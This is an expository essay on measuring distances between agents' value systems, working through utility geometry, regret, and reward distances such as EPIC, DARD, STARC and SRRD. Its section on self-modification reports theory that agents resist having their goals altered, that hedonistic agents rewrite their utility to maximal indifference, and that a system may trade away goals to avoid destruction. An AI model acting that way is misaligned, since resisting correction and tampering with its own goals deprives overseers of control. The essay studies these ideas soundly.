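# Measuring distance between the value systems of agents that can modify their own values

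## Values, self-modification and what a distance must do

A distance between value systems is a number that measures how much two agents differ in what they want. A value system is whatever an agent uses to rank outcomes, and an agent is anything that chooses its actions by such a ranking, including people, companies and chess programs. Machine-learning researchers already compute such distances, mainly to check whether the goal a program has learned from data is close to the one its designers intended. Voting theorists have mapped the space of possible preferences to describe an electorate with no particular leaning.

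Most of this work assumes that values are constant. But some agents can change their own values, so two agents that agree now may later disagree. Each such agent has a self-modification rule, which maps its present state to its next value system or to a probability distribution over possible next value systems. A small cause may produce a large change. A snapshot distance compares only the agents' present values and leaves out the rule. A distance that includes the rule still has to start from a snapshot distance.

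### Rankings, utility functions and reward functions

The simplest value system is a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. A ranking settles choices between outcomes that are certain, but it leaves many choices under risk open. *Values*, a page of notes on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what makes something an agent), describes an agent that can go left, which leaves the world as it is, or right, which may lead to a good outcome or a bad one. Ranking good above neutral and neutral above bad is not enough to decide which way to go. A utility function settles the choice by giving every outcome a real number. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. *Values* treats the utility function as an idealisation, since most things that one might call agents don't contain one. Any error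 in that idealisation therefore carries over to a distance between two utility functions.

Consider three outcomes, a, b and c, which count equally, and three agents whose utility functions list the values of a, b and c in that order:

- u = (1, 0.9, 0)
- v = (0.9, 1, 0)
- w = (0, 0.1, 1)

The first agent likes a best and b almost as much. The second has the same tastes with a and b exchanged. The third wants the exact reverse of the first, since w equals 1 − u at every outcome. A fourth function, (1, 0.1, 0), ranks the outcomes just as u does, but the ranking omits how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. If both agents may choose between b for certain and a coin toss between a and c, the agent with u takes b (expected utility 0.9 against 0.5) and the other takes the coin toss (0.5 against 0.1).

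In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences a utility function can represent. Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015), in *Geometry on the Utility Space*, restate the conditions for preferences over lotteries, which are probability mixtures of outcomes. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries; its preferences must not form a cycle; no outcome may be so good or so bad that probabilities stop mattering; and mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison must not change the preference. When these conditions hold, a utility function represents the agent's preferences, and those preferences determine the function except for its zero point and unit.

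Multiplying every value by a positive number α and adding a constant β changes the expected utility E of each lottery to αE + β, so the order of the lotteries stays the same and the agent makes the same choices. Conversely, once the best outcome is set at 1 and the worst at 0, the agent's preferences fix every value in between. The value of b is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between b for certain and a lottery that yields a with probability p and c otherwise. For u that probability is 0.9. The agent's choices don't determine the two numbers at the ends, so (10, 9, 0) and (3, 2.8, 1) describe the same agent as u does, and we call all three value systems equivalent. w is not equivalent to u because the multiplier has to be positive. Chichilnisky (1983), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*, makes the same contrast with rankings, where the numbers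 can undergo any transformation that keeps their order, while the numbers in a utility function can undergo only a change of zero point and unit.

Because the unit of utility can be chosen freely, a distance between utility functions can compare patterns of preference but not intensity of feeling. The drop from a to c is 1 in u and 10 in (10, 9, 0), and neither number measures how much the agent minds. Durand and colleagues stress that putting everyone's utilities on a common scale does not justify comparing one agent's gain with another's loss.

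Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, uses a third kind of value system. A reward function gives a number R(s, x, s′) to each step in which the program takes action x in state s and arrives in state s′. The program's policy, its rule for choosing actions, does well if it brings a high total, with rewards counting for less by a factor γ at every step into the future. More changes are harmless here than for utility functions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, rely on a theorem that two reward functions order all policies alike exactly when one turns into the other by some combination of these operations:

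- multiplying all rewards by a positive number;
- moving reward among the possible next states of an action while its expected reward stays constant;
- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step for some function Φ of the states.

Potential shaping changes rewards without changing how they rank policies. Along any path, the added terms cancel, except for a last term that shrinks to zero and a first term that depends only on the starting state, which no policy can influence.

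### Three outcomes make a circle

With three outcomes, every value system can be drawn as a point on a single circle. Subtracting a utility function's mean from each of its values removes the choice of zero point. For u, the mean is 0.633 and the result is (0.367, 0.267, −0.633). The coordinates of every such result sum to zero, so the results all lie in a plane. Dividing the result by its length then removes the choice of unit and leaves a point on a circle of radius 1. For u, the length is 0.779 and the point is (0.471, 0.342, −0.813). Two utility functions land on the same point exactly when they are equivalent, so one angle identifies each value system.

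The angle is zero at the value system that ranks a and b equal and c below them, and it increases towards a preference for a. Then u is at about 5 degrees, v at about −5 and w at about 185, directly opposite u. Each of the six strict rankings of three outcomes covers 60 degrees, with ties at the borders. The agents with u and v therefore rank the outcomes differently but are only about 10 degrees apart, on either side of a border.

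For n outcomes, the same two steps remove two of the n dimensions, so the value systems form a sphere of dimension n − 2. With four outcomes, this is the surface of an ordinary ball. Durand and colleagues point out that these steps determine the shape of the space but not the lengths on it. For example, scaling every utility function so that its lowest value is −1 and its highest is 1 turns the three-outcome circle into a closed loop along six edges of a cube, and distances along the edges differ from distances along the circle.

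An agent that is indifferent among all outcomes has no place on the circle. Its utility function is constant, so subtracting the mean leaves (0, 0, 0), whose length is zero, and we cannot divide by it. A better formula would not help, because dividing any utility function by a million makes it almost constant without changing the preferences it represents. In the space that merges equivalent functions, total indifference is therefore arbitrarily close to everything, and Durand and colleagues show that no distance is consistent with this. Chichilnisky sets the lowest value at 0 and the highest at 1, and gives total indifference a place as an isolated point, separate from the single connected piece that contains all other preferences.

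### Metrics, pseudometrics and a distance that always exists

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) sets out the definitions that most later work on reward functions follows. A pseudometric d gives every pair a distance of at least zero, and the distance from anything to itself is zero. It is also symmetric, so that d(x, y) = d(y, x), and obeys the triangle inequality d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). A metric is a pseudometric in which only identical things are at distance zero. That extra condition is undesirable for raw utility or reward functions, because different lists of numbers, such as u and (10, 9, 0), can represent the same values. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) gives the same reason for preferring pseudometrics. A pseudometric that is zero exactly between equivalent utility functions becomes a metric on the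 circle, where equivalent functions are merged into one point.

The triangle inequality is also useful in practice when the true reward function is hard to consult. Gleave and colleagues propose building a stand-in that is easier to consult and lies within a known distance ε of the true function, then comparing all candidates with the stand-in. The distance from any candidate to the true function is then at most ε more than its distance to the stand-in.

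A metric always exists, even for agents whose values change at random, abruptly and out of proportion to the cause. Let the distance between any two different things be 1, and the distance from each thing to itself be 0. This distance is clearly symmetric. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), because if x and z differ, then y differs from at least one of them, so the right-hand side is at least 1. The construction works for any set of things, including value systems, self-modification rules and whole agents.

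This distance is also nearly useless. It puts u at distance 1 from both v, with which it almost agrees, and w, its exact opposite. An agent that edits its value for b from 0.9 to 0.9001 moves as far as one that reverses all its values. It is therefore easy to show that a distance exists, and harder to find one that reflects how much two value systems differ.

### Four tests for a distance

Gleave and colleagues judged reward distances by five criteria. A good distance should be a pseudometric, ignore differences that do not matter, take little computation to approximate, remain reliable when the sample of situations changes, and predict how well a trained program will perform. Four similar tests suit value systems of any kind.

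**Equivalent value systems must be at distance zero.** The straight-line distance between lists of numbers fails this test. It puts u about 12 units from 10u, which represents the same preferences, but puts 0.001u less than 0.002 from 0.001w, which represents the opposite ones. More generally, Skalse and colleagues point out that rescaling can make this distance as large or as small as one likes. The distances they propose pass the test, because they are zero exactly when two reward functions put all policies in the same order.

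**Distance tracks what would be lost.** Regret is what one value system loses, by its own measure, when another makes the choice. If the agent with v picks one of the three outcomes on behalf of the agent with u, it picks b and the regret is 0.1. If the agent with w picks, it takes c and the regret is 1, the whole range of u. Skalse and colleagues turn the idea into two inequalities. Written for utility functions, a distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever v rates lottery y at least as high as lottery x,

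u(x) − u(y) ≤ U · (max u − min u) · d(u, v).

A small distance then guarantees a small loss as a share of what is at stake. The distance is complete if there is always a pair of lotteries for which the loss is at least a constant L times the same product, so a large distance means a proportionally large loss is possible. The same U and L must work for all value systems.

A distance that tracks losses must depend on the choices an agent will face, because the losses do. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who ranks A over B over C and a program that has learned to rank A over C over B. The program chooses correctly while A is available, but picks the worst outcome when A disappears. They also note that regret is always zero in an environment where actions have no effect, so no distance can guarantee a loss in every environment. Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs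 of reward functions in small random environments. The distance of Gleave and colleagues had a correlation of 0.778 with regret. Keeping the same construction but changing how it measures size reduced the correlation to 0.052.

**Small measurement errors should cause only small errors in distance.** Nobody can measure an agent's utilities exactly. The all-or-nothing distance fails this test because any error takes it from 0 to 1. On the circle, small errors can cause large changes when an agent is close to total indifference. For example, errors of one thousandth in two entries can turn the values (0.501, 0.5, 0.5) into (0.5, 0.501, 0.5), which moves the point on the circle by 120 degrees. For an agent with strong preferences, such as u, errors of that size move the point by a fraction of a degree. The test can therefore hold only for agents that keep some minimum distance from indifference.

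**The distance can be estimated.** According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, computing Gleave and colleagues' distance exactly requires every possible transition, which is feasible only in small environments. Elsewhere, the distance has to be estimated from samples, and the estimate can be misleading. Skalse and colleagues tested one of their own distances on Reacher, a simulated robot arm with a continuous range of positions. They compared a reward function with a copy that differed only by potential shaping, so the true distance was zero. The estimate was about 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the exact reverse of the reward function. They suspect the error arises because the method adds up absolute values, so all noise counts as distance. The estimates still put the candidates in the right order, which may be all that a designer needs, but they could not have shown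 that two agents have the same values.

### Self-modification

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal model of an agent that can change itself. In the usual model, an agent alternates between acting on its environment and receiving a percept (its sensory or other input). In the paper's model, each action is a pair, (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁), where ǎₜ acts on the world and uₜ₊₁ is the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent stays unchanged if it chooses its current utility function. In a parallel version, the agent chooses its next policy and its utility function stays constant.

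The agent's powers are deliberately overstated in the model, which permits any modification at any moment. A proof that such an agent does not modify itself therefore also covers agents with fewer opportunities to do so. The second part of the action, as a function of the history so far, is a self-modification rule as defined above. Because percepts may be random, the next value system may be random too. In general, a self-modification rule need not be chosen by the agent, and a fault in the agent's own code can be one.

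### Why an agent would keep its values, and when it would not

A capable agent might never change what it wants. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions, and that this is one of the "drives" that appear unless designers counteract them. In his example, as retold in Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists being altered to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

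In the running example, the agent with u considers which outcome its future self will pick. If it keeps u, its future self will pick a, which is worth 1 under u. If it switches to v, its future self will pick b, which is worth 0.9 under u. If it switches to w, its future self will pick c, which is worth 0 under u. The agent judges all three futures by u, its current function, so no switch can gain anything and most switches lose value. The loss from a switch is the regret in the second test.

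Everitt and colleagues found that the argument holds only if the agent foresees how a modification will change its later actions and judges the future by its present utility function. They proved what happens when these assumptions are met and when they aren't.

A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will hold at that moment. It therefore has a strong incentive to adopt a function that gives the highest possible value to everything, since no other plan scores better. In the running example, it would exchange u for (1, 1, 1), which represents total indifference. This is the only value system with no place on the circle, so the angle can't measure the change in values in the clearest case of an agent that wants to change them.

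An agent is called "ignorant" if it evaluates outcomes with its current utility function but predicts its future actions as if self-modification could not affect them. Such an agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident. The size of such a change doesn't depend on any reason for making it.

Only the realistic agent, which meets both assumptions, behaves as Omohundro expected. If its first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. This result covers only the actions the agent actually takes, not what it would do in situations that never arise. Suppose that outcome a is always available. The agent with u can then rewrite itself to (1, 0, 0.9) without losing any utility, because its future self will still pick a, but its values will have moved a long way round the circle. Goal preservation in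 this sense is therefore compatible with a large distance between old and new values. The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. An agent that misjudges the effects slightly each time could drift from its original goals as the errors accumulate.

Recent work has criticised arguments that, like Omohundro's, infer that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same intermediate ones. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects, in the case of self-preservation, that what serves one of an agent's goals need not serve the whole set. The same objection applies to preserving a single goal. A robot that keeps its love of chess will tend to play more chess, but this may not serve its goals overall if it also cares about other things. The objection has less force against the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, because the utility function in that theorem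 already contains every goal with its weight. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that an analysis by Gallow still finds a bias towards preserving desires, which is a weaker claim than that almost all systems have a drive to preserve them.

Even a realistic agent may change its values when others respond to them. The theorem excludes such cases because it assumes that the agent's modifications do not affect what it perceives. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mentions an agent that rewrites its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then make deals with it. Self-Aware Systems describes a poor system that accepts payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated one that gives up part of its goals to escape destruction. In such a trade, u determines the least the agent should accept in return. The agent with u, facing one choice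 among the three outcomes, should accept v in return for anything it values at more than 0.1, but w only for something it values at more than 1.

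## Choosing a distance between two fixed value systems

There are three main ways to build a snapshot distance. The first counts the pairs of outcomes that the agents rank in opposite order, the second measures the angle between their utility functions, and the third measures regret, the loss to one agent when the other chooses for it. In the running example, the three methods give different answers about which agents are close.

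### Counting reversed pairs

The statistician Maurice Kendall introduced the counting method in 1938. The distance is the number of pairs of outcomes for which the two agents prefer different members. The agents with u and v disagree only about a and b, so their distance is 1. The agents with u and w disagree about all three pairs, so their distance is 3, the maximum for three outcomes.

John Kemeny extended the count to rankings with ties in 1959. Each agent gives a pair of outcomes the score 1 if it prefers the first, −1 if it prefers the second and 0 if it is indifferent. The distance is half the sum, over all pairs, of the absolute differences between the two agents' scores, so a tie set against a strict preference counts as half a reversal. The triangle inequality holds for each pair, and therefore for the sum, so the distance is a metric on rankings.

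Both versions ignore strength of preference, so they put u at distance 0 from (1, 0.1, 0). Suppose two agents with these utilities must choose between b for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of a and a 90% chance of c. The agent with (1, 0.1, 0) is indifferent, since both options are worth 0.1 to it. The agent with u values b at 0.9 and the lottery at 0.1. If the first agent chooses for the second and picks the lottery, the second loses 0.8, most of the range of u.

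The count also doesn't depend on where in the ranking a reversal occurs. Swapping the two best outcomes adds as much to the distance as swapping the two worst, although an agent that can always have its favourite loses only from the first swap. When two outcomes are nearly tied, a tiny measurement error can reverse their order and add 1 to the distance.

Counting reversed pairs makes sense when the data contain only orderings, as ballots do, and the agents will choose between outcomes that involve no uncertainty. Two agents with the same strict ranking then always make the same choice, so a distance of zero guarantees zero regret.

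### The angle between utility functions

The angle distance is the angle between two points on the circle from the previous section. Multiplying their coordinates outcome by outcome and adding the products gives the cosine of that angle. The cosine is about 0.98 for u and v, which are 10.4 degrees apart, and −1 for u and w, which are 180 degrees apart.

This cosine is also the Pearson correlation ρ, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Gleave and colleagues use it to define the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent value systems to 1 for opposite ones. It equals the sine of half the angle, which is half the straight-line distance between the two points. The Pearson distance between u and v is 0.09.

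Angle and Pearson distance always rank pairs of value systems in the same order, but only angles add up along the circle. The shortest path around the circle from v to (1, 0.1, 0) passes through u, and the angles along it are 10.4 and 49.6 degrees, which add up to the 60 degrees between the end points. The Pearson distances along the same path are 0.09 and 0.42, which add up to 0.51, slightly more than the direct distance of 0.50. The angle is therefore the better choice for adding up many small changes.

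The angle reflects strength of preference, unlike a count of reversed pairs, which is why u is almost 50 degrees from a function with the same ranking. The angle does not depend on which choices the agents will face, so it suits cases where the utilities are known but the future options are not.

### Regret

Measuring regret requires a set of options. Suppose each agent picks one of the three outcomes on behalf of another. The agent with v picks b, which gives the agent with u 0.1 less than its best outcome and the agent with (1, 0.1, 0) 0.9 less. The agent with (1, 0.1, 0) picks a, which gives the agent with v only 0.1 less than its best. Regret is therefore not symmetric, so one agent may safely delegate to another that could not safely delegate back.

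Regret over a fixed set of options also breaks the triangle inequality. The agent with (1, 0.1, 0) loses nothing if the agent with u picks for it, and the agent with u loses 0.1 if the agent with v picks. Under the triangle inequality, the agent with (1, 0.1, 0) would lose at most 0.1 if the agent with v picked for it, but it loses 0.9. Averaging the losses in both directions, as Skalse and colleagues did in their experiments, restores symmetry but not the triangle inequality. The average between v and (1, 0.1, 0) is 0.5, which is still more than the sum of the other two averages, 0 + 0.1.

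A stricter version takes the worst case over all pairs of lotteries. The agent with v is indifferent between getting a for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of b and a 10% chance of c. The agent with u values a at 1 and the lottery at 0.81, so it can lose 0.19, almost twice what it loses when the only options are a, b and c.

| Pair | Reversed pairs | Angle | Pearson distance | Regret when picking a, b or c | Worst regret over lotteries |
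|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u and v | 1 of 3 | 10.4° | 0.09 | 0.1 each | 0.19 |
| u and (1, 0.1, 0) | 0 of 3 | 49.6° | 0.42 | 0 each | 0.80 |
| v and (1, 0.1, 0) | 1 of 3 | 60° | 0.50 | v loses 0.1, the other 0.9 | 0.91 |
| u and w | 3 of 3 | 180° | 1 | 1 each | 1 |

In these four pairs, the worst regret over lotteries is between 1 and 2.1 times the Pearson distance. It has no such relation to the number of reversed pairs, since one reversal goes with a worst regret of 0.19 in one row and 0.91 in another. The Pearson distance is therefore a fair substitute for worst-case regret when the options are unknown. When the options are known and only one party's loss matters, as when a person hands a decision to a program, regret measures that loss directly, and its asymmetry is useful.

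### Rewards that arrive over time

An agent that acts over many steps has a reward function, and potential shaping can make equivalent value systems look very different. Suppose the three outcomes are states of a small world. At each step the program moves to any state or stays where it is, then receives a reward equal to the value under u of the state it is in. The discount factor γ is 0.9. A program that starts in a and stays there receives a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it moves to c and stays there, it receives 0.

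Shaping these rewards with a potential Φ that is 10 at c and 0 elsewhere adds 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. The reward for moving from a to c rises from 0 to 9, but each later step in c now earns −1, and those losses add up to 9 after discounting. The total for going to c is therefore still 0, and the total for staying in a is still 10. Yet the Pearson distance between the original and shaped rewards over the nine possible steps is 0.90, almost as large as for exact opposites.

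### EPIC

The distance of Gleave and colleagues is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It removes shaping first and measures the Pearson distance afterwards. The first stage replaces each reward by a canonical form, a standard version that all shaped copies share:

C(R)(s, x, s′) = R(s, x, s′) + E[γR(s′, X, S′) − R(s, X, S′) − γR(S, X, S′)].

Here E is an average over a random action X and two random states S and S′, all drawn independently. Shaping that raises the potential of s lowers the reward for leaving s and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so the formula cancels the change by subtracting that average. A similar cancellation removes the potential of s′. The last term centres the result.

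For the shaped step from a to c, with all three states equally likely, the calculation runs as follows:

- the step itself pays 9;
- steps out of c pay −6.367 on average, and 0.9 times this is −5.73;
- steps out of a pay 3.633 on average, which the formula subtracts;
- all nine steps pay 0.3 on average, and the formula subtracts 0.9 times this, or 0.27.

The result is −0.633, which is u(c) minus the mean of u. The unshaped reward gives the same number. So in this world, EPIC's first stage has the same effect as subtracting the mean from a utility function.

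The second stage computes the Pearson distance between two canonical forms, weighting each step by a coverage distribution. If every step has equal weight, the shaped copy is at distance 0 from the original. The reward functions built from u and v are 0.09 apart, as the utility functions were.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If two programs act optimally for reward functions R₁ and R₂, the second program's loss as measured by R₁ is at most

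16K · ‖R₁‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R₁‖ is the size of the first reward function. The number K describes how well the coverage distribution matches what the programs do: K times the coverage of any step must be at least the probability that either program takes that step at any given time. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a version for continuous spaces needs an extra smoothness condition. The bound holds even in environments that nobody has tested, provided that the coverage condition holds there.

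The bound can be very loose. In the three-state world, with three actions and equal coverage of all 27 combinations of state, action and next state, K is 27. The bound for u and v is at least 300, but the actual loss is 1, because staying in b collects 9 instead of 10. Even the worst policy loses only 10. The theorem guarantees that the loss vanishes as the distance approaches zero, but it gives no useful estimate for a moderate distance in this example.

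### DARD and impossible steps

EPIC averages over every combination of states, including steps that can't happen. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because a step that is impossible during training may be possible later. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a reward function learned from data has no reliable values for such steps. Their example is a home robot teleporting across a room. The training data contains no such step, so its learned reward is likely to be arbitrary, but EPIC still includes it in the average.

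Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, draws next states from a model of the environment. The canonical form becomes

R(s, x, s′) + E[γR(s′, X, S″) − R(s, X, S′) − γR(S′, X, S″)],

where S′ is a state that can follow s and S″ is one that can follow s′. Potential shaping still cancels, and the second stage is again the Pearson distance. The fix is incomplete, because the last term pairs S′ with S″ although S″ follows s′ and need not be reachable from S′. Wulfe and colleagues accept this error on the grounds that such steps are at least close to possible ones, and report that learned reward functions were fairly insensitive to it.

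In two simulated settings, one with several agents navigating and one with a robotic arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained programs significantly better than the alternatives when the reward functions were learned. But it relies on the environment staying much the same between learning and use. EPIC is therefore safer if the rules of the environment may change and the rewards are known everywhere, while DARD suits learned rewards in a stable physical setting.

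### STARC

Skalse and colleagues describe a whole family of distances, which they call STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. Each member follows the same three steps.

1. **Canonicalise.** Apply a linear map that gives two reward functions the same result exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by moving reward among the possible next states of an action. EPIC and DARD remove only the shaping.
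2. **Normalise.** Divide the result by its size, unless it is zero. Any norm will do as the measure of size, including the difference between the best and worst totals that any policy can achieve.
3. **Measure.** Take the distance between the two standardised functions, using a norm or any metric that agrees with a norm up to constant factors. The angle qualifies.

One canonical form that they use in practice is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL:

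c(R)(s, x, s′) = E[R(s, x, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

S′ is now drawn from the states that actually follow action x in state s, and V(s) is the expected discounted total reward from s under some fixed policy. Averaging over S′ removes the effect of how an action's reward is divided among its possible next states. Shaping by Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the terms in V cancel the shaping. In the three-state world, a program that moves at random has an expected total of 6.33 from any state, and VAL again returns the utility minus its mean. EPIC and STARC give different answers only in worlds where some steps are impossible or actions have random results.

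Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete in the sense of the second test in the previous section, with policies in place of lotteries. So if an agent chooses between policies by R₂, the worst loss under R₁, as a share of the range of totals that policies can achieve, is between L · d and U · d, where d is the distance and L and U are positive constants. The theorems assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, that the factor γ is below 1, and that the environment is fixed. L and U depend on that environment and on the choices made in the three steps, but not on the reward functions.

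The upper bound follows from limiting the error on each step. If two standardised reward functions differ by at most δ on every step, any policy's discounted totals under the two differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). R₂ can overrate one policy and underrate another by that much, so choosing a policy by R₂ loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ). Undoing the normalisation expresses this loss as a share of what is at stake.

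The argument for the lower bound is geometric. A policy determines how often the program takes each possible step, with later occurrences discounted. The policy's total reward is the sum of each step's frequency multiplied by its reward. The frequencies that policies can produce form a solid region, so some two policies have equal totals under R₂ but different totals under R₁. The difference under R₁ grows with the angle between the two reward functions.

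Together the bounds imply that any other sound and complete distance agrees with STARC up to constant factors. If d₁ is complete, L₁d₁ is at most the worst-case regret as a share of the range, and if d₂ is sound, that regret is at most U₂d₂. So d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂, and swapping d₁ and d₂ gives the reverse bound. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve significantly on STARC distances.

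Their own experiments suggest that this conclusion is too strong for practical purposes, because distances that are equivalent up to a constant factor can still perform quite differently. In the random environments of the previous section, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL with the same norms. But among normalised versions of VAL, which all have the same guarantee, the correlation ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 depending on the norms. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a variant that removes only potential shaping and weights steps by their probability. The theorems narrow the choice to a family of distances, but experiments are still needed to find which member works best.

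### Faults in EPIC and DARD

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete. EPIC's regret bound scales with the size of the reward function, which can be enormous even when the choice of policy barely changes the expected reward. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for one state and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the other leaves the expected reward of every action unchanged. If two reward functions with exactly opposite preferences both receive this addition, and their original rewards are much smaller than 1,000, the correlation between them is close to 1. EPIC then assigns them a small distance, although the best policy for one is the worst for the other.

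EPIC can also make the opposite error, assigning a positive distance to two reward functions that order all policies alike. Suppose a program can earn reward for only one action in one state. The first reward function gives it 1 if it then stays in that state and a small positive amount if it moves to a second state. The second function swaps these rewards. In any environment that offers only these two results, the best policies under both functions take the action as often as possible, and the two functions order all policies the same way.

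Whether the first is a fault depends partly on the purpose of the comparison. Moving reward among next states is harmless only while the probabilities of those states stay the same. Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that would hold when the environment changes, and for that purpose EPIC is right to count such differences. The second fault is harder to excuse, because the two functions in that example agree whatever the probabilities are.

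DARD's canonical form removes shaping but can change a reward function in ways that shaping cannot, so it is unclear whether the result orders policies as the original did. Applying the transformation a second time may change the result again. DARD also has no proven bound on regret. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle, whatever the program does. Two reward functions give 0 for every possible step and differ only on impossible ones. All policies are equally good under both, but DARD assigns the two functions a positive distance because its last term uses impossible steps.

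### Sparse transitions

Any distance that averages over steps also has a problem when data are scarce. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* gives the example of a ten-by-ten grid with at least 10,000 conceivable combinations of start, action and end. A program that can move only to neighbouring squares will cover fewer than 400 of them. The usual estimate of EPIC's averages divides the sum of the sampled rewards by the number of steps expected under full coverage, so a missing step counts as a reward of zero.

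Leaving steps out of the sample has a large effect on the canonical form. In a test with eight states, every step had a true reward of 1, and 1,000 simulations added random shaping to it. The canonical form of one step should have been 0 every time, and it was when the sample included every step. Its standard deviation was 2.84 when a third of the steps were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

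The paper's remedy is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, or SRRD. Like DARD, it averages over the steps that follow each state in the data, but its centring term covers the whole sample. These averages alone don't remove all the shaping, because the states in them no longer match. SRRD therefore adds four more averages, which replace the leftover potentials with potentials of later states, chosen to cancel in pairs. Two of the four still use steps that the data may lack, though it probably contains at least some of them.

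A theorem in the paper bounds the shaping that remains after each method, relative to the size of the rewards. The bound for SRRD is half that for DARD and a third of that for EPIC, assuming that hardly any steps are missing along the directions in which the program actually moves. The difference between SRRD and DARD comes from dividing by the number of terms in the canonical form, which is eight for SRRD and four for DARD. Without that division, the two bounds are equal, so the case for SRRD over DARD has to come from experiments.

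In experiments in two simulated 20-by-20 worlds, SRRD needed smaller samples than EPIC or DARD to show that a reward function and its shaped copy were equivalent. When the program could move only to adjacent squares, which kept coverage below 10%, EPIC did little better than a direct correlation of the raw rewards.

A second experiment comes closer to the problem of comparing agents. The experimenters inferred or specified reward functions for agents with different behaviour, then identified the agent behind each unlabelled function by finding the nearest labelled ones. They tested seven domains, from grid worlds to hospital records, with four kinds of reward function. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. With hand-specified rewards in the combat game StarCraft II, SRRD identified the agent correctly 76.5% of the time, against 67.4%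 for EPIC. With hospital records the gap was smaller, 59.2% against 56.5%. SRRD's advantage was greatest for hand-specified rewards. The experimenters had deliberately shaped some of these, and SRRD removes shaping.

The experiments did not include STARC. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* objects that VAL must estimate a value function through repeated computation, which partly defeats the purpose of comparing rewards without training a program. This is a fair point about computation, but VAL only evaluates one fixed policy, which may be random, and never has to search for the best one. SRRD is attractive when the only evidence is a small set of recorded steps, but STARC offers the stronger guarantee when one can sample freely from the environment.

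### Total indifference

No metric can include total indifference and also respect the natural sense in which value systems are close. As the previous section showed, shrinking a utility function brings it arbitrarily close to indifference without changing the preferences it represents. Since u, u/10, u/100 and so on represent the same preferences, they would all have to be the same distance from indifference. But they also approach indifference, so that distance would have to be zero. By the same argument, w would be at distance zero from indifference. The triangle inequality would then put u and w at distance zero from each other, although they are exact opposites.

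Each method avoids this result but has a drawback. The Pearson correlation divides by the standard deviation of each list, which is zero for a constant function, so EPIC's formula is undefined for such a function without an added convention. Kemeny's distance between the ranking in which all three outcomes tie and any strict ranking is 1.5, but this measure ignores strength of preference.

STARC skips the normalisation when the canonical form is zero, so total indifference is at the centre of the sphere and every other value system is on the surface. With straight-line distance and a sphere of radius 1, indifference is 1 away from every other value system and opposites are 2 apart. Skalse and colleagues also mention an angular version that sets the distance from indifference to any other value system at 90 degrees. If that distance is the same for every value system, it can't be smaller than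 90 degrees, because opposites are 180 degrees apart and the route between them through indifference must be at least as long.

Regret is one reason to place indifference so far away. An indifferent agent may take any option, so an agent that delegates to it can lose everything at stake, while the indifferent agent loses nothing if others choose for it. A symmetric distance must use one number for both directions, and STARC's completeness theorem relies on the larger loss.

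Because indifference is an isolated point, an agent whose preferences fade from u to u/10, then to u/100 and so on, stays at distance 0 from its original values. If it then reaches (0, 0, 0), the angle jumps to 90 degrees. Without normalisation, there would be no jump, because indifference would be an ordinary point and u/10 would be nearer to it than u is. But the distance would depend on arbitrary units. In experiments by Skalse and colleagues, versions of VAL without normalisation had a correlation with regret of at most 0.171. A practical compromise is to report an agent as indifferent when the differences between its utilities are no larger than the measurement error, and to compute an angle only for other agents.

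### The choice of weights

All the angles so far give a, b and c equal weight. Other weights change the mean of each utility function and the contribution of each outcome to the correlation. Suppose a and b share the remaining weight equally:

| Weight of c | Angle between u and v | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|
| one third | 10.4° | 0.09 |
| 1% | 55.5° | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 118° | 0.86 |
| 0 | 180° | 1 |

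The two agents agree that c is much worse than a and b, but disagree about which of those two is better. Their agreement about c counts for less as the weight on c falls. Changing the weights can also change which of two value systems is closer to u. With equal weights, u is much closer to v than to (1, 0.1, 0). When c has a weight of 1%, u is a little over 55 degrees from both. When c has no weight, u is the opposite of v and equivalent to (1, 0.1, 0), because only the preference between a and b is left.

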